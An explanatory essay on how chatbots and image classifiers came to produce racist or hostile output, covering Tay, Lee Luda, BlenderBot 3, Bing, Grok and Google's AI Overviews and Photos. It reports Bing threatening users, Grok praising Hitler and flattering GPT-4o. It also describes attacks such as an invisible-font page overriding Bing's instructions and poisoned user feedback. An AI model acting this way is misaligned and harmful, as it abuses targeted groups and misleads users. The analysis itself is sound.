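Microsoft's apology for Tay blamed an organised attack, but also took "full responsibility" for failing to foresee it. The instructions on /pol/ support the claim that the attack was organised, but it may not have been hard to predict, since a stranger found the weakness on the first day. According to flyingpenguin, the command probably came from ALICE, an older chatbot library that anyone could inspect.

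*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) argued that all software that learns from the public has this kind of vulnerability. It argued that developers may not know what a program will do, but they know it may behave in ways they did not plan and should prepare for that. The three researchers had published a similar warning in 2008. Internet users had also corrupted earlier chatbots, according to NDTV, including one from *Bot or Not?*, a 2014 game.

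Miller and colleagues said that employees should have monitored Tay closely, and that this would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public. Someone would have had to approve each tweet before it appeared. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds per tweet, this would have taken eight or nine people working at once, or somewhat more at busy times. Microsoft could easily have afforded this for a first day, though not for a chatbot with millions of users.

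Simpler precautions were also available. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar, cited by MIT Technology Review, recommended blocking replies to words such as "Holocaust" and preventing Tay from repeating users' comments. Tay already gave prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man killed by New York police in 2014, but Microsoft had apparently not prepared one for the most obvious question a neo-Nazi might ask. CNNMoney noted that Microsoft had filtered the public text it used to build Tay but did not seem to filter what the chatbot picked up after launch.

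News stories nevertheless blamed Twitter users more often than Microsoft. In *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) examined 56 stories and found that 40% held users responsible, while 17% held Microsoft responsible. A third of the stories treated Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" harmed by its abusers, and only 12% described women or minorities as the victims. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues concluded that users are responsible for their own messages, but only Microsoft is responsible for Tay's. This seems right, because users controlled what they typed, while Microsoft chose the platform, the filters and whether to publish replies automatically. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the computer scientist Bryson (2016) agreed that Microsoft "should have known better", but gave it credit for admitting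 the mistake.

### Lee Luda and the private messages

The chatbot Lee Luda learned prejudice without an organised attack. The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab released it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. Scatter Lab also ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, to which people submitted private conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. Science of Love gave them relationship advice.

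Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* explains that the company trained the chatbot's model on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from 600,000 people, without removing names, telephone numbers or addresses. The company also built a bank of 100 million messages from women in their twenties. When someone wrote to Lee Luda, the program picked one of these real messages and sent it as the reply.

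The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021) reports that Lee Luda also used a Korean racial slur for Black people and, when asked about trans people, answered "Yuck, I really hate them". Other users accused the chatbot of bigotry towards disabled people. The Korea Times (2021) adds that some of its answers contained the names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had used the advice app.

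A chatbot that picks its replies from a bank of stored messages can produce hateful ones in two ways. The message may contain a slur, which somebody probably typed in a private chat and which a search for offensive words could have removed. Or a harmless message may become hateful in context. "I really hate them" could have been a remark about mosquitoes or exams, but it is hateful when the program sends it in answer to a question about a minority. Checking the stored messages one by one cannot reliably prevent this, so the developer also has to make the program check each reply against the conversation before sending it.

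Scatter Lab withdrew Lee Luda in January 2021, within weeks of its launch. In April the country's privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations involving personal data, not for the chatbot's hateful remarks. The apps' terms had mentioned "new service development", but the regulator ruled that users could not have understood from this that their messages would be used for a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, with details such as first names and locations.

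Users also sued Scatter Lab. In June 2025 a Seoul court rejected the company's argument that the training counted as "scientific research" that needed no consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won ($73 to about $290). Scatter Lab appealed, Lee (2025) reported the following month in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

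By then, Scatter Lab had already relaunched the chatbot, in October 2022, with a model that wrote new sentences instead of sending stored messages. This makes the chatbot less likely to repeat a stranger's private message word for word, but it can still pick up prejudice from the conversations it learns from, as any language model can.

### BlenderBot 3 and dishonest teachers

Meta released BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, partly to collect conversations and feedback. The chatbot had 175 billion weights and could search the web. Meta built it on its language model OPT, whose training data included Reddit discussions, and fine-tuned it on conversations that people had written for the purpose. Users could mark a reply as good or bad and give a reason, for example that it was rude or made no sense. Meta planned to use this feedback to train later versions, so users could not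 change the weights of the version they were talking to.

Within days, users and journalists had published replies in which BlenderBot 3 repeated antisemitic claims about Jewish wealth and power and said Donald Trump was still president. Since Meta had not yet trained the chatbot on the public's conversations, these replies must have come from its earlier training, the web pages it retrieved or the users' prompts. Delaying training on new conversations does not remove prejudice the model has already learned.

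Meta reported that users flagged 0.11% of BlenderBot 3's messages as inappropriate, based on feedback from a quarter of participants covering 260,000 messages. That is about 290 messages. The true number of offensive replies could be higher, because someone who has tried hard to get a racist answer has little reason to report it.

Hostile users can also corrupt the feedback by praising abusive replies and marking decent ones as offensive. *Learning from Data in the Mixed Adversarial Non-Adversarial Case* (2022), by researchers at Meta, compares ways of limiting the damage, using a test in which some people label messages honestly and others give misleading labels. One approach looks for suspicious labels individually. Another judges each person's labels together and gives less weight to everything from users who seem unreliable. The second approach worked best in most of the settings tested.

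An invented example shows why. Suppose that one user in ten is hostile, and that a classifier disagrees with 80% of hostile users' labels and 10% of honest users' labels. For any single label that the classifier disputes, the chance that it came from a hostile user is

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%.

When the classifier disputes one label from a person, the chance that the person is hostile is close to 50%, so discarding every disputed label would also discard a lot of honest feedback. If the classifier disputes four out of five labels from the same person, and each label is independent evidence, that chance rises to about 99%.

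A patient attacker could exploit the method by labelling honestly for a while before starting to lie. The method could also discount accurate reports from members of a minority, who may recognise an insult that the classifier and most other users miss. If they report it repeatedly, their labels will look unreliable, and the system will learn less from the users who know most about the problem.

Meta later trained an updated version, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations with the public, using such methods to reduce the influence of hostile users. In Meta's tests, people preferred the new version, and it gave safer replies to difficult prompts. Learning from the public can therefore improve a chatbot's behaviour if the developer has time to sort through the conversations before training on them.

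### How current assistants use chats

The makers of today's large assistants, like Meta with BlenderBot 3, normally use chats only to train later versions. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations if users' settings allow it, and in 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats. Both companies exclude business customers' conversations by default. An assistant may also save notes about a user and add them to the context of that user's later chats, but this does not change its answers to anyone else.

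The delay prevents one person's abuse from entering the weights and reaching other users within hours. Developers can remove personal details and hateful messages, limit how much any one account contributes and test the new model before releasing it. If it behaves badly, they can restore the previous version. The developers of a chatbot that changed continually in public could do this only if they had saved earlier copies and noticed the change in time.

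Users can still influence later models without hostile intent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and encouraged bad decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company had not caught the problem in its tests before release. It concluded that the ratings had probably contributed, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

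## Chatbots that copy the tone of what they read: Bing, Grok and Google's AI Overviews

A chatbot can also turn hostile during a conversation, even though its weights don't change, because it tends to match the tone of the text in its context. The hostility may come from the user, from an angry thread on social media or from a web page that the chatbot retrieves. The operator's instructions can make the hostility worse.

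### How a few hostile messages change the next one

The effect can build up quickly. Suppose that 1% of the conversations in the training data are quarrels, and that half of the messages in a quarrel are hostile, compared with 5% in other conversations. Each hostile message then multiplies the odds that the conversation is a quarrel by ten, and a model that minimises its loss adjusts its prediction of the next message accordingly.

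| Hostile messages so far | Chance that this is a quarrel | Chance that the next message is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% |

The chatbot's own replies also become part of the context, so once it has written one insult, another becomes more probable, even if the user has calmed down. Real models do not calculate this formula, and real messages depend on one another in more complicated ways, but training rewards predictions that roughly match it. Post-training works against the effect with examples in which an assistant answers a rude message calmly.

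A question can have a similar effect without containing a rude word. Someone who asks why the people of a certain town are so dishonest assumes that they are. A model that mainly imitates will tend to offer an explanation rather than an objection, because an explanation continues the text more smoothly.

### Bing's insults and threats

Microsoft released a chat feature in its search engine Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. It ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and could search the web. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which it insulted and threatened them, though the best-known replies were not racist. It insisted to one user that the year was still 2022, and told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him.

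One of the threats depended on a web search. A user named Marvin von Hagen had posted the chatbot's confidential instructions on Twitter. Five days later, he asked the chatbot what it thought of him. It found his post and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", adding that its rules mattered more than not harming him. The model's context held a set of secret rules, evidence that this user had exposed them and a request to judge him. The model probably wrote a threat because that is a likely next line in such a story.

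In *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies with the wrong tone. Microsoft believed that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone people used with it. Microsoft said most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting.

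The example of the quarrel suggests that a chatbot would reflect the tone of the text it is given, but Microsoft offered no experiment to support either this explanation or the one about long sessions. Long sessions cannot fully explain the behaviour, since the threat to von Hagen drew on a search result. Microsoft had also had some warning. In November 2022, a user of its support forum posted replies from a test version of the chatbot, including "You are either desperate or delusional."

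Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, and it soon raised the limit to six. Hostility has less time to build up in a short conversation. The company also changed the system prompt so that the chatbot would end a conversation when it disagreed with the user. These measures changed what the model read and limited how much, but the model could still write threats. Cristiano Giardina later built a web page with a message in an invisible font colour that overrode Microsoft's instructions and brought back the earlier persona, code-named Sydney.

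### Grok before July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posts many of its answers publicly on X. Users can tag it under any post to ask a question, and it replies in the same thread. Its context can include messages from strangers who are already arguing, and its reply may reach a large audience before anyone at xAI has seen it.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes two incidents from earlier that year that showed how far an instruction could change Grok's answers. In February, users found that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began to bring up the unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. One user who wanted to check a pitcher's pay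 got a reply that never mentioned baseball.

xAI attributed the May replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. It promised to publish its system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review. In the same month, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and in later replies it blamed a programming error.

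The baseball reply is unusually clear evidence that the instruction caused the behaviour, because nothing in the user's question could have suggested South Africa. In most other cases the user's words, the thread and the instructions all encourage the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Sixteen hours in July

Musk announced on 4 July 2025 that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend, the company added instructions to the public system prompt for Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective views from the media were biased. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI separately changed the code that supplies Grok with instructions, and that change was live for 16 hours.

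The most notorious thread was about floods in Texas that had killed children at a Christian summer camp. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called the dead children "future fascists". Grok replied with a remark about the surname and the phrase "every damn time", an antisemitic meme that people post in response to Jewish names. When asked what the phrase meant, Grok said the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and added a string of stereotypes. A user then asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question". When someone asked why, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

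Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, while other users got it to write violent rape stories. Grok had also said that a woman in a video screenshot owned the Steinberg account. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods, and the woman seemed to have no connection to the Steinberg account.

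Grok's abuse extended beyond English and targeted more than one group. Turkey blocked some access to Grok after it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. xAI stopped Grok's text replies on the afternoon of 8 July, deleted many of the posts and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it.

Musk first blamed the users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This fits the people who spent the day trying to get Nazi slogans out of it better than it fits the first remark about the surname. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that Musk later spoke of a "system prompt regression", which moved part of the blame to his own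 company.

### The three lines

xAI published a fuller account at the end of that week. The change of 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. To find out which of them mattered, the company ran ablations, which means taking out part of a system and testing it again. If the abuse stops when one line is missing, that line was contributing to it.

The tests pointed to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third told it to answer "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what was already in the post.

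None of these lines is an instruction to be racist. The second would make Grok friendlier in a friendly thread, but under a hateful post it amounts to an instruction to be hateful. xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to prioritise matching the earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly or refusing, and to reinforce whatever leanings users brought to it. The instruction to be engaging also led it to set aside its usual values in some cases. xAI had in effect told Grok, which already tends to copy the tone of its context, to do so more.

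Ablation can mislead if the abuse appears only when Grok has both permission to offend and an order to copy the thread. Removing either line would then stop the abuse, so each would look like the sole cause. xAI gave no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with each line removed, so outsiders cannot tell how the three lines worked together. Many people had blamed the public line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI deleted on 8 July but did not include among the three.

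Grok's own explanation during the episode was that Musk's "recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. This is weak evidence about the cause, because users on X were already discussing the update, and a chatbot asked about its behaviour will produce a plausible account whether or not it has information about its own code.

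### Was the model at fault?

xAI's statement said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Musk, however, remarked that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model, the network that pretraining produces. If he was right, the trouble started long before anyone restored three old lines.

The fault did depend on the model in one sense, because an instruction can only draw out what a model is already able to write. The three lines do not mention Jews, Hitler or surnames. Grok could have picked up the phrase "every damn time" from other posts in the thread, but it needed material from its training to explain the meme, recognise the name as Ashkenazi and list matching stereotypes. A model trained without any antisemitic writing would have followed the same instructions by being blunt and chatty about something else.

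Musk's remark does not explain the timing, because the training data did not suddenly get worse on the night of 7 July. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* considers whether X's users, whose posts help to train Grok, had become more hateful since Musk bought the network. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, thought this was possible but could not be checked without seeing the data. As Engadget points out, a gradual change in users' posts would not explain a sudden change in Grok after one update.

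Any large model trained on the web will learn antisemitic memes, and a chatbot needs to have learned them to help a moderator or a teacher recognise them. This is not a defect in itself, but it doesn't explain why such mild instructions were enough to make Grok praise Hitler.

Speaking before xAI published the three lines, Messing said he suspected Grok's training and doubted that the public instruction about political correctness could have done so much by itself. He argued that a developer should prevent racist replies during post-training, or at least run a separate program that detects them. Relying on the system prompt alone, he said, would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape." Futurism, citing The Information, reports that someone who had worked closely with Grok's models took a similar view. This person thought that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies,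 but that the version released on X lacked some basic controls that developers usually add after pretraining.

Other experts put more weight on the prompt. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and still predict the next word. On that view, a model told not to fear giving offence is more likely to write like people who describe themselves that way, some of whom are racists.

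These explanations are compatible. The restored instructions best explain when the abuse began, and limited post-training best explains how extreme it became. The model learned the abusive language itself in pretraining. xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the underlying language model is accurate about the trigger, but it is misleading about the other causes because a different sentence might trigger similar abuse even after the three lines are removed.

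The repair did not show whether the instructions or Grok's training was mainly at fault, because xAI changed several things at about the same time. It removed the old instructions, reorganised the surrounding code, added a block on hate speech and released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. Any of these could have helped. A better test would give the three lines and the same threads to other companies' chatbots. If those stayed civil, the weakness would lie mostly in Grok's training. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI has published its system prompts but disclosed little about its training data or alignment methods, so outsiders can inspect little beyond the part of the system that is easiest to change.

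### When a chatbot reads about itself

Grok 4 soon called itself "MechaHitler" too, for a different reason. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web when users asked for one. It found the viral posts about the earlier incident and answered "MechaHitler".

This failure happened without a hostile user and after the old instructions had been removed. News coverage of the previous failure had become the context for this one, much as von Hagen's tweet had for Bing. When users asked what it thought about a subject, Grok 4 also searched for what xAI or Musk had said about it. xAI responded by changing the system prompt again, adding an instruction to base answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions.

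Such a line covers only what Grok has said about itself and leaves the underlying problem in place. A chatbot with a search tool may retrieve hateful text on any subject, and it has to distinguish the text it is reporting on from what it says in its own voice.

### Abuse on request

In March 2026, X users asked Grok for "vulgar" posts, and it produced racist abuse and mocked football disasters. These users had asked for something offensive, as Tay's users had when they told it to "repeat after me". Grok's remark about the name Steinberg was different because nobody had dictated it.

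Insults that nobody requested are better evidence of how a chatbot behaves in ordinary use than insults a user asked for, which mainly show that the model can write them and that no safeguard stopped it. Counting both kinds together would make a chatbot look worse the more people tried to provoke it.

A fan who asks a chatbot for a vulgar joke about a rival club may expect nothing worse than swearing, but the model fills in the details from what people have written about football, which includes racist chants and taunts about the dead. Much like a hostile thread, the word "vulgar" raises the probability of everything that tends to appear in vulgar posts.

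Musk's earlier complaint that Grok was too eager to please fits these posts better than those of July 2025. It is still a poor defence on a public network, where the people insulted can read the abuse as easily as the user who asked for it. A company could choose to allow swearing and refuse racial abuse, but the chatbot would then have to separate two things that often appear together in the text it learned from.

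### "Alone with" an African, an Indian or an Algerian

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that its Gemini models write above the ordinary search results. In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that the Overviews gave very different advice to people who typed that they were alone with a member of some group, depending on which group they named. Tangermann and Christian (2026) repeated the searches and got similar results, which they reported in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*.

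The French comedian Alicia C'est Tout then posted a video comparing an Italian with an Algerian. Saliou (2026) describes the video in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) and *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (Drecksler, 2026) contain further examples.

| The user is alone with | Reported advice |
|---|---|
| an African | If you feel unsafe, lock the door, move somewhere safe and call emergency services |
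| a Briton | Make a cup of tea |
| an Italian (in French) | Enjoy the Italian charm, but trust your intuition if you feel unsafe |
| an Algerian (in French) | If you feel in danger, call the police or send a text message for help |
| a Haitian | Nationality does not change the fact that you are simply with another person |
| someone from Virginia Beach | A safety warning |

None of these answers is rude. Advice about locking a door is sound for someone in real danger, and a toxicity classifier would probably give it a low score. The racism appears only when someone changes one word of the search and compares the answers, so a company that reviewed each answer separately could easily approve them all.

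The users had not been hostile either, so Gemini was not copying their tone. Nothing in "I'm alone with an Algerian" shows whether the writer is frightened, bored or in love. To answer, the model has to infer the situation, and the nationality is almost the only clue.

Google replied on X on 20 August that the results were "not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It said the problem was not specific to any one group. According to Drecksler, it also told Futurism that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag. This may explain why the summaries mentioned danger, and why even the Italian answer contained a mild warning. But all these searches contained the word "alone", so the flag can't explain why the answer about the Algerian mentioned the police while the one about the Briton mentioned tea.

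Google published no technical explanation of that difference, so the cause can only be inferred. Most likely, Gemini had learned to associate some nationalities with danger and others with charm, as GPT-3 had linked Muslims with violence. These associations would then have determined the answer when the safety flag introduced the topic of danger. Virginia Beach and Haiti do not fit this explanation well, which suggests that the wording of the search and chance also affected the results.

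The summaries also draw on web pages, and a hostile page could have put the warning into the context. Google's *AI Overviews*, an account of the feature's early mistakes in 2024, explained that some summaries had repeated satire or trolling from discussion forums, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Satire was most likely to get through when few serious pages dealt with a question, and there are probably few about being alone with a Norwegian.

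Saliou's tests make retrieved pages a less likely main cause. She tried similar statements on the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. All three tended to favour Western nationalities over several African ones, to different degrees, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous. Chatbots from three companies are more likely to have learned the same prejudices from similar training data than to have retrieved the same bad pages. The comparison is not exact, because ChatGPT and Claude gave such answers only when she rephrased the statement as a direct question.

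Nobody has a reliable figure for how often the summaries gave racist advice. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, the search researcher Mitra (2026) reproduced a hostile answer about Muslims but not about Christians or Hindus, while other people reported similar answers about other religions. Mitra explains that results almost certainly vary by place, time and user, and that Google may also pick at random among the model's probable answers. A screenshot proves only that an answer occurred once, so to measure a bias, someone would have to repeat each search many times for each group.

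Google's fix was piecemeal. Searches that named a nationality began to give neutral answers after Futurism contacted Google, but the warning about Virginia Beach remained. The French video appeared three days after Google's reply. Hajdari reports that by 26 August, HuffPost was getting general answers or requests for more context when it repeated the searches. Then on 2 October, *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026), in the Russian tabloid Life.ru, reported the same pattern in Russian. Gemini suggested a pleasant time with a Belarusian, but for an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people from the Caucasus, it advised assessing the threat and finding a crowded place. Life.ru is a weak source, but its report is what one would expect if Google had corrected particular searches and left the association in the model.

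## Image recognition systems that gave people racist labels

In 2015, Google's new photo app labelled pictures of two Black people "Gorillas". Google removed the label, a piecemeal fix of the kind it later used for AI Overviews. The word was harmless in itself, but the app had applied it to the wrong pictures. Other image systems learned from lists of labels that contained slurs and accusations, so they could insult people even when they worked as designed.

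### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel, which record the amounts of red, green and blue. The early layers of an image classifier combine neighbouring pixels and respond to edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into textures and shapes, and the last layer computes a raw score for every label on the classifier's list. A formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. It raises the number *e*, about 2.72, to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total of all the results.

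Suppose "person" gets a raw score of 5, "gorilla" gets 4 and every other label gets far less. Softmax gives "person" about 73% and "gorilla" about 27%. If a shadow falls across the face and the two raw scores swap, the percentages swap too, and the app shows the wrong label. In this calculation "gorilla" is one position in a list, like "bicycle" or "cake", so a mistake that would horrify a person counts the same as any other.

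Photo services usually attach several labels to a picture, so they can score each label separately and keep those above a cutoff. *What Google sees in an image*, by the search consultancy RESONEO, gives the example of a picture of hiking boots in the snow, to which Google attached 100 labels, starting with "Footwear" at 0.99, "Snow" at 0.98 and "Shoe" at 0.97. Because each label is scored separately, the same picture can get both "People" and "Animal".

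### The missing gorillas

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. Soon afterwards Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn software developer, found that it had grouped pictures of him and a Black friend under "Gorillas", a comparison that racists have used against Black people for centuries. He posted a screenshot on Twitter. A senior Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, replied about two hours later, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*.

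NDTV reported that Google's first measures included temporarily removing the gorilla label and the ability to search for gorillas. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, the company also promised longer-term work on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on recognising dark-skinned faces.

The temporary removal lasted for years. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test of the app with 40,000 images. Searches found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking these words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked. Some of the missing ape pictures appeared in searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo", so the app had analysed them and Google was blocking only the names.

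The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported a smaller test, with 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans, so the block had apparently widened since 2018. Apple's app also failed to find most primates, although it found a picture of Gorilla Tape because the word appeared in the photo. Both apps found lemurs. Google said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm", and Apple declined to comment. Alciné told the newspaper that he was going to "forever have no faith in this A.I."

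More recent evidence is indirect. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user's complaint that Google Photos was still withholding results for certain words in August 2026. Searches for "weed" and "cannabis" failed in both the classic search and the newer Gemini search, but "hemp" found the pictures. ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* mentions complaints that the Gemini search struggles to find a monkey at the zoo. A deliberate block would explain this, but so would an ordinary fault, since users also complained that the new search could not find text in pictures.

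Facebook made a similar mistake in 2021, when it asked people who had watched a newspaper's video of Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about "Primates". Facebook apologised and switched off the recommendation feature. Blocking the word "gorilla" would not have prevented this, because the system used a broader label.

### Changing only the skin colour

In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril describes a Berlin lawyer whose iPhone 8 filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". The research group AlgorithmWatch compared one of these pictures with a slightly altered version. Apple's software labelled both "People", but added "Animal" only to the version with darker-skinned characters. Google's image-labelling service, Google Vision, added "Mammal" to the same version. AlgorithmWatch then darkened the skin of other cartoon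 characters, which in most cases was enough for Google's service to label them as animals.

In 2020 AlgorithmWatch tested Google Vision with a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer. The service labelled the object "gun". When the testers put a light overlay on the same hand, the label became "tool". AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that Google apologised and restricted the "gun" label to high-confidence results.

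Edited pictures are better evidence than embarrassing screenshots because the shape, pose and background stay the same while the colour changes. But AlgorithmWatch tested only a few pictures, many of them cartoons, and Apple's software was erratic in general. It had also labelled a white AlgorithmWatch employee's children "Animal". The tests show that darker skin can change a label, but not how often it does so in ordinary photographs.

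### Missing faces, dark photographs and equal penalties

Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the company had trained Google Photos on too few pictures of Black people. If they were right, the fault was a common one. *FairFace* (2019), which introduced a more balanced collection of faces, cites a finding that about 80% of the faces in most large collections had lighter skin.

A shortage of training photographs of Black people can explain both why a network fails to recognise a Black person as a person and why the wrong label was "gorilla" and not "tree". If nearly all the people in the training photographs have light skin, brightness alone separates people from gorillas almost perfectly. Relying on brightness then lowers the loss, so training pushes the network towards it.

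Poor exposure may make the problem worse. A camera that sets its exposure for a bright background can leave a dark face with little visible detail. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the pixels of a well-lit face might range from 100 to 220, and those of an underexposed face from 15 to 45. The eyes, nose and mouth then differ from the surrounding skin by only a few points, so the network relies more on the overall colour. AlgorithmWatch's overlays are consistent with both explanations, since darkening a picture would change its label under either one. To separate them, someone would have to train the same network on a balanced collection and test whether it still failed on badly lit faces.

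Kayser-Bril adds that the people who tagged the training pictures may have used racist tags on purpose, but nobody has reported evidence of this in Google Photos. He says outsiders cannot identify the causes without an independent audit.

The usual loss function does not penalise some wrong labels more than others. If a picture shows a person and the classifier gives "person" a probability of only 10%, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, whether the other 90% went to "gorilla" or to "tree". Engineers can write a loss that penalises some confusions more heavily, but they have to think of those confusions beforehand. According to the former employees, Google had not asked enough staff to try the app before its launch, so the company learned from a customer that the app confused people with gorillas. Years later, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal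 testing. Google fixed the problem before selling the product, a person familiar with the incident told The New York Times.

### When to show a label

Even a network that weighs all errors equally can use its labels cautiously. Let *p* be the probability that a label is right, and let a wrong label do *c* times as much harm as a missing one. Showing the label has an expected cost of *c*(1 − *p*), and withholding it has an expected cost of *p*. Showing it is therefore better only if

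*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + 1).

| Harm of a wrong label compared with a missing one | Confidence needed to show the label |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as great | 90.9% |
| 1,000 times as great | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 times as great | 99.9999% |

If a photo app fails to label a gorilla, the user has to scroll to find the picture from the zoo. If labelling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times worse, the app should use the label only when it is more than 99.9% certain. Few photographs may reach that score, and the score may be wrong, because a network trained on few dark-skinned faces can give a high score to a wrong label when it processes another.

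Checking the 99.9% is also laborious. If one label in 1,000 were wrong, testers would still have a 5% chance of finding no mistakes among 3,000 labelled pictures (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They would therefore need about 3,000 correct "gorilla" labels in a row to be reasonably sure that the error rate was lower. If the harm were a million times as great, they would need about three million.

Even a tiny error rate can cause a scandal in a popular app. Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018, according to WIRED. If each of them had only 100 pictures of people, one error per billion pictures would still produce 50 insulting labels. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". She told The New York Times that people seldom need to label a gorilla, and that the benefit did not outweigh the harm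 of a mistake.

The long block on the gorilla label is therefore weak evidence that the software still confuses Black people with gorillas. When The New York Times showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a newer tool for searching with photographs, it returned pictures of other gorillas but did not name the animal. The computer scientist Vicente Ordóñez suspected that Google and Apple could now tell primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations. If he is right, the label stayed blocked because even a rare error could damage the companies' reputations, not because errors were common. The block also makes Google's promise of better recognition hard to check, since users never see the result.

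### Slurs as categories

A better classifier does not help if its list of labels contains slurs. Several image collections got such labels from WordNet, a database of English words from Princeton University. WordNet sorts nouns into groups of synonyms and links the groups by statements such as "a coffee table is a table". Researchers who wanted pictures of every kind of thing could use it as a ready-made list of categories, but like a dictionary, it also included insults.

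Researchers at MIT and New York University used this list to build 80 Million Tiny Images. Antonio Torralba of MIT, quoted in a SeenThis repost of The Register's report, said that the team had copied 53,464 nouns directly from WordNet. A program entered each noun into image search engines and saved the results. It relied on the search engines' own filters, and nobody checked the pictures for offensive content. Search engines tend to return pictures published next to the search term, so a search for a slur would probably return photographs that people had already posted with it.

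*Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) showed that several categories in a dataset of 79 million images were slurs. One of them, the N-word, held nearly 2,000 images, according to VentureBeat, and the dataset also included the labels "rape suspect" and "child molester". Accusations like these are bad labels even when they aren't slurs, because a face gives no evidence of a crime. About 23% of the images, or roughly 18 million, had people in them.

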